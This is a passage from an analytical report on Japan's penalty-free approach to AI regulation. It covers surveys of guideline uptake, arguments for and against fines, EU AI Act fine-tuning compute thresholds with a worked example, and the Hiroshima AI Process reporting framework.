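The available surveys are less encouraging. In 2026 MIC and METI had survey results on how many businesses knew of and used the guidelines. At the March meeting, Toshiya Jitsuzumi of Chuo University warned that the survey had gone mainly to the guidelines' core audience, all of whom ought to be using them, and that the results showed the work was only half done. An MIC official agreed that surveying IT trade bodies had made awareness look high. Awareness was lower among local governments. Ema attended, but the minutes record no remark by her.

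Even a willing company may be unable to comply fully. Hiroaki Sakuma of the AI Governance Association, an industry group, told the same meeting about a survey of its members, to which 47 of 115 replied. About nine in ten of those did not know whether their suppliers and other outside partners were using AI. Companies with more developed governance were more aware of such gaps, so a company that reports no problems may not have looked for them.

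Schwab and colleagues offer some outside evidence. They searched official sources in twenty jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, including the EU, and coded 101 laws, guidelines and strategies for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing AI, prohibiting certain uses, and reporting serious incidents. None of Japan's 25 relevant provisions were in binding law that addresses general-purpose AI, but many were worded as obligations.

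Government purchasing partly explains how the guidelines and the law work without penalties. Under the 2026 guideline on buying generative AI, suppliers must meet testing requirements, and officials verify a system before release and after a major update to the model. A company that refuses cannot sell to the government. Yoshinaga points out that the purchasing rules also apply the principles of the Guidelines for Business. These voluntary principles can therefore become contract conditions for government suppliers.

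The study's broader claim, that guidance can compel companies in Japan even without a contract, has much weaker support. It rests on one anonymous Japanese expert, who said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of national-security screening of telecommunications suppliers, in which the government issued guidance and everyone understood which supplier it meant. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which records what documents require, could not have detected this effect without the interview.

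The telecommunications example may also not apply to AI. The study found that guidance from financial regulators works well because they already supervise the firms that receive it. Telecommunications companies have a similar relationship with their ministry. The AI Promotion Act creates no licence that a ministry could withhold from AI developers, so they are probably less likely to follow a hint from officials.

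Courts could also give companies a reason to follow the guidelines. Kozuka, another member at the March meeting, argued that a developer who follows socially accepted procedures should not count as negligent, and that the guidelines could describe those procedures. Hirano added that Japan's Civil Code does not define negligence and that judges look to society's general rules. If judges came to treat the guidelines as such rules, a company's failure to follow them could help a victim win compensation. But Hirano also noted that there are few court decisions on new technologies, so for now this is mostly a prediction.

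### The case for penalties

In *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題* (2025), Keita Nakayama of Waseda University accepts that omitting penalties from the act helps protect Japan's competitiveness. But he argues that companies cannot tell where legal conduct ends or what they must watch for, and that this uncertainty may hold back innovation. The act also leaves open who is responsible when an AI product injures someone. In April 2026, METI published a guide to how existing civil law applies to AI, which addresses part of this question but does not bind courts.

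Nakayama's criticism can support a case for fines, though he does not call for them. Concern for reputation restrains a company only if it has a good reputation to lose and outsiders learn what it did. Where that concern is too weak, careless firms can undercut careful ones, as Ema warned. Penalties under existing laws mostly come after harm, and they do little to make companies look for dangers beforehand or disclose near misses.

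Supporters of the present system can argue that fines might make companies less open with officials. Schwab and colleagues describe an Indian proposal that keeps incident reports free of penalties for this reason. The argument is strongest for a company that reports its own mistake and much weaker for one that conceals a serious incident. Japan could penalise concealment without adopting a comprehensive AI law.

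The government has left itself room to adopt stronger rules. The act requires it to review how the law is working, and the parliamentary committees asked it to consider binding measures, in proportion to risk, if existing laws and guidelines can't deal with new dangers. Yoshinaga accepts that the approach depends on trust, and that the government may need stronger rules if voluntary compliance fails. Officials would need to know about incidents to judge whether it has failed, but companies currently have no general duty to report them.

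## How did IFI compare Japan's approach with those of the EU and the United States?

In two policy recommendations for Japan's G7 presidency in 2023, IFI argued that countries should keep their own AI rules and make them work together. It did not argue that Japan's approach was better than those of the EU or the United States. More direct comparisons came from guests at events that IFI co-organised, and most of these concerned the EU AI Act, the binding law that the EU adopted in 2024.

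### Interoperability in place of one law

In *Pathways to AI Governance Coordination* (Recommendation No. 21, March 2023), IFI asked the G7 to hold AI everywhere to fundamental human rights and democratic values. It also asked governments to respect the laws, customs and culture of each region and industry, while ensuring "commonality as much as possible".

Ema, who edited the recommendation, says late additions like this helped secure agreement. The phrase makes common rules an aim rather than a requirement. A similar phrase, "where possible", qualifies the call for international standards. This wording let people from different legal systems support one text, but it provides no way to judge when a country has departed too far from the others.

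In 2023, G7 ministers wrote of fostering "interoperability across governance frameworks". That September, IFI described two possible meanings in Recommendation No. 23, *AIの責任ある展開に向けて*. One is shared technical standards, which let people compare AI systems from different countries. The other, as Ema put it in slides from the same month, is that countries keep different rules but follow comparable steps to identify, assess and deal with risks. This demands less of governments than mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the other's approvals and both adjust their procedures.

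If AI only makes an existing process more efficient, IFI preferred to interpret or extend current rules. But it wanted governments to consider new legislation where nobody can tell how existing law applies, where vulnerable people need protection, or where a system runs without human involvement and responsibility becomes unclear.

IFI also conceded in a footnote that when an AI product crosses borders, someone has to adapt it to a particular country's law. Naohiro Furukawa, a lawyer at the Japanese AI company ABEJA, gave an example at a July 2025 webinar recorded by Tokyo College. A developer might gather copyrighted works in bulk under Japanese law and train a model for the Japanese market. In the EU, owners can opt their works out of commercial training, so the developer might have to retrain the model before selling it there. Comparable risk assessments can't remove this kind of legal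 difference.

Outside IFI, Habuka and Socol de la Osa found a high degree of interoperability among the G7 members' AI rules in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. In May 2025, however, Yoichi Iida of the communications ministry raised concerns about how well the EU AI Act fitted with the Hiroshima AI Process.

### Should Japan copy the EU?

IFI and Tokyo College co-organised five webinars called "Dealing with the Brussels Effect" between December 2024 and July 2025. The term refers to EU rules spreading beyond the EU because foreign companies adapt to them. Ema moderated the discussions, and none of the panellists represented IFI.

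The first webinar drew 583 people, according to Tokyo College. One of them asked about Japanese legal experts who wanted a law like the EU's. The four panellists who answered all opposed a comprehensive law.

Toshiya Jitsuzumi of Chuo University said that AI changes too fast for comprehensive hard law and mostly changes the amount of risk, not its type. He would reconsider if AI created entirely new risks or came close to self-awareness. But more risk of a familiar type can be enough to justify a new rule. For example, a biased screening tool used by hundreds of companies can harm far more applicants than one biased recruiter.

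Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University feared that a comprehensive law would discourage Japanese companies from taking risks in development. She preferred general guidelines and binding rules for particular sectors, and pointed to amendments Japan had already made to its finance and digital platform laws.

Furukawa thought existing laws were enough and saw no justification for regulating an act only when someone uses AI to do it. A law against AI-generated falsehoods, for example, would have to cover human-made ones too. This is a good argument about deepfakes, but it does not apply to duties such as testing a model before release, which have no human equivalent.

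Fumiko Kudo of Osaka University also relied on existing laws, except for sharing information about serious incidents, where she wanted a statute.

The agreement among the four is weak evidence, because the panel included none of the legal experts the question was about.

They differed more over how far the EU's rules would spread. Yoshinaga expected a smaller effect than the GDPR's, the EU's data protection law, because AI start-ups would move to wherever development was easiest. Furukawa agreed but warned that Japanese firms doing contract work for others could still be affected. Jitsuzumi expected governments to borrow from the act for their own minimum rules or purchasing standards. As a member of the Cabinet Office study group, Kudo was watching the EU with interoperability in mind, but she did not estimate the size of the effect.

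Jitsuzumi's forecast has held up fairly well, since Japan's own Guidelines for Business now include the EU's list of high-risk uses.

Two companies illustrate why the effect is uneven. Muneki Nemoto, risk manager at the telecommunications group NTT, told the second webinar that by January 2025 the group had a policy of banning worldwide any AI practice that Japan, the United States or the EU prohibits. ABEJA took no special steps. Furukawa said it sells only in Japanese, by individual negotiation, and has no EU office, so he considered its services outside the act.

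The webinars were also meant to give Japanese companies a say in the EU's rules. About 1,000 people helped draft the EU's code of practice, a voluntary text that developers of general-purpose AI models can follow to show they comply with the act. Kudo knew of about three from Japan, including herself. At the third webinar, Akiko Murakami of Japan's AI Safety Institute said Japan was good at complying with rules but not at making them. Ema urged companies to propose changes instead of waiting for someone to explain the finished text.

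### A worked example: fine-tuning a large model

Many Japanese companies fine-tune existing models, which means training them further on their own data. Kudo and others had asked the EU when such a company takes on the legal duties of a model's provider. The European Commission answered in draft guidelines in April 2025, and Kudo attributed the answer to Japan's requests.

The answer depends on compute, the total number of calculations used in training. At the fourth webinar, Nemoto recommended a simple estimate:

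compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from.

Suppose a Japanese firm takes an open model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 19 trillion tokens. The original training took about 6 × 70 billion × 19 trillion, or 8 × 10²⁴, calculations. That is 80% of 10²⁵, the level above which the EU presumes "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm. NEC's Kazuhiro Yoshinaga put Meta's Llama 3-70B at about this level.

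The firm then trains the model on 10 billion tokens of Japanese business documents. This takes 6 × 70 billion × 10 billion, or 4.2 × 10²¹, calculations. By Nemoto's figures, ten Nvidia A100 chips could do it in about a month.

| EU guidelines | Compute above which the firm becomes a provider | Tokens needed to reach it | Does the firm become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, April 2025 | One-third of 10²², or 3.3 × 10²¹ | 8 billion | Yes |
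| Final, July 2025, if the original model's compute is known | One-third of 8 × 10²⁴, or 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 trillion | No |
| Final, July 2025, if it is not known | One-third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion | No |

For this firm, the final threshold is 800 times higher than the draft threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below it. But if the original developer doesn't disclose how much compute it used, the firm's threshold drops by a factor of 80, so the firm has a reason to choose a model whose developer publishes the figure.

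NEC's Yoshinaga also warned that further training could push a model just below 10²⁵ past that level and leave the firm responsible for the whole model. Our hypothetical firm would need nearly 5 trillion more tokens to do this, far more than it plans to use. The final guidelines also limit a modifier's duties to its own changes. A firm above the threshold that sells in the EU would have to document those changes and appoint a representative there. The EU could fine providers of new models from August 2026.

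Japan sets no compute threshold, so under the Guidelines for Business the firm should take the voluntary precautions expected of both developers and providers, such as checking its data for bias. These guidelines apply to the firm even though the EU's rules for model providers do not. But if the firm sold the model in Europe as a tool for screening job applicants, the EU's separate duties for high-risk uses, once in effect, would apply regardless of compute.

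Compute is easy to measure but a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is. Kenta Oono of the AI company Preferred Networks said that a small model trained on well-chosen data might match a much larger, older one. Kudo doubted that compute had much to do with risks such as weapons development or loss of control. Nemoto shared some of these doubts, but he valued a clear number that companies could plan around.

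Between April and July 2025, the European Commission raised the general threshold for these models from 10²² to 10²³ without amending the act, as its summary of the final guidelines confirms. This also bears on the case for soft law, because it shows that a binding law can leave technical details to guidelines that officials revise quickly. The 10²⁵ figure is harder to change because it is in the act itself.

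### A voluntary alternative

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) is Japan's main contribution to international AI rules. Its reporting framework opened in February 2025, and the OECD published the first 19 responses that April, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework*. Organisations answer questions about how they manage risk, secure their systems and identify AI-generated content. They decide how much to disclose and do not need an outside audit.

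By November 2025, 24 organisations had taken part. Nine were Japanese and seven American, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The University of Tokyo (2026), reporting on an event that IFI co-organised, described Japan as taking the lead in this kind of disclosure. Japan has the most participants, but their number doesn't measure the quality of their reports.

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) drew on interviews with participants, which covered 11 of the first 19 organisations according to *The HAIP reporting framework* (2025). The organisations wrote for different readers. Some wanted to be visible to the G7 and OECD, some hoped to influence regulators, and others wanted to reassure business customers.

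Companies told the team that preparing a report exposed gaps between their policies and practice. Smaller companies liked that the format required no expensive audit. But the questions overlapped, and firms that only provide services had to answer the same ones as firms that build models. The OECD removed old versions when a company updated its report, so readers could not easily check whether the company had kept its promises.

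These findings come from organisations that chose to take part, and they do not establish that reporting made any AI system safer. An outside evaluation by the think tank Brookings also found internal benefits, but it found that the reports were hard to compare, that it was unclear who they were for, and that verification needed to be stronger.

*Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) gives companies practical advice based on the interview findings. A company should appoint a coordinator, begin with documents it already has, and state whether the report covers one model, a service or the whole organisation. It should answer every question, and if it has not taken a measure, it should say so, explain why and give a date for reviewing the matter. It should update the report every year, or the OECD may remove it.

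The handbook puts honesty above perfection, which makes it easier for a cautious company to join. But a company could admit to the same weakness every year without consequence. Reports may also contain little new information. The telecommunications company KDDI, for example, used generative AI to draft its answers from public documents within seconds, and staff then checked them.

According to MIC, version 2.0 of the framework opened on 28 May 2026 and combines multiple-choice and written answers to attract smaller organisations. The new format should make reports easier to compare, but it still does not provide verification.

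### The United States

IFI has published little on US policy. Recommendation No. 21 mentions a 2022 bill in Congress on algorithmic accountability and New York City's plans for auditing hiring tools. No. 23 notes that the US government and seven companies agreed on voluntary safety commitments in July 2023.

Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS, a guest at a March 2023 seminar, said governments did not need to create AI-specific rules immediately (*Report on International Trends in AI Governance*, Institute for Future Initiatives, 2023). Safety rules for commercial aircraft, for example, already apply when an aircraft uses machine learning. He considered technical standards especially important.

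In January 2025, Murakami described a lack of major national decisions in the United States, while individual states proposed rules and rejected the strictest ones. That July, she said the new federal AI Action Plan was meant to spread American AI worldwide without regulation, while the EU used law to protect rights and develop its own economy. Her remarks were brief, and neither IFI nor its guests compared US and Japanese policy in detail.

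### Did Japan risk standing alone?

Hiroyuki Sanbe, who has no IFI post, argued for binding law before the webinars began. He is a lawyer at Atsumi & Sakai and an invited professor at Osaka University. In *EU・米国・中国におけるAI規制の動きとIT企業に求められる対応* (2023), a February talk to a business association, he said that the EU, the United States and Canada had drafted similar AI laws, and that Japan had to decide whether to join them or take a different approach.

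Sanbe thought similar laws would make it easier for Japanese firms to export and for foreign companies to invest in Japan. He also thought that relying on soft law alone would weaken national security and public trust. One of his examples was a Japanese company that supplied face recognition to British police. A court found the police's use of it unlawful, and Sanbe argued that with clear rules the company would have looked for other customers. This is plausible, but one case is not enough to show that regulation helps exports in general.

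He was right about the EU, whose act entered into force in August 2024. Kudo said in March 2025 that no major change was possible because the act was already in force. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU did not abandon these duties, and the same amendment banned apps that use AI to create fake nude images.

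Sanbe expected a US federal data privacy bill to pass with support from both parties, but it lapsed, as did Canada's AI bill. In 2025 the US government turned against regulation and, according to Kudo, asked the EU to withdraw its code of practice.

Some US states have moved in the direction he predicted. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), since January 2026 California has required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

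Japan is therefore not alone in lacking a comprehensive AI law, but unlike the EU and California, it does not legally require developers of advanced models to report serious incidents. Such a requirement would probably apply mainly to foreign developers. Kudo said in March 2025 that only about 5 to 15 companies worldwide had built models with systemic risk, and she doubted that any were Japanese. Since many of these companies already have to prepare incident reports elsewhere, Japan could require a copy with little extra work for them. This would apply IFI's idea of interoperability to a binding rule.
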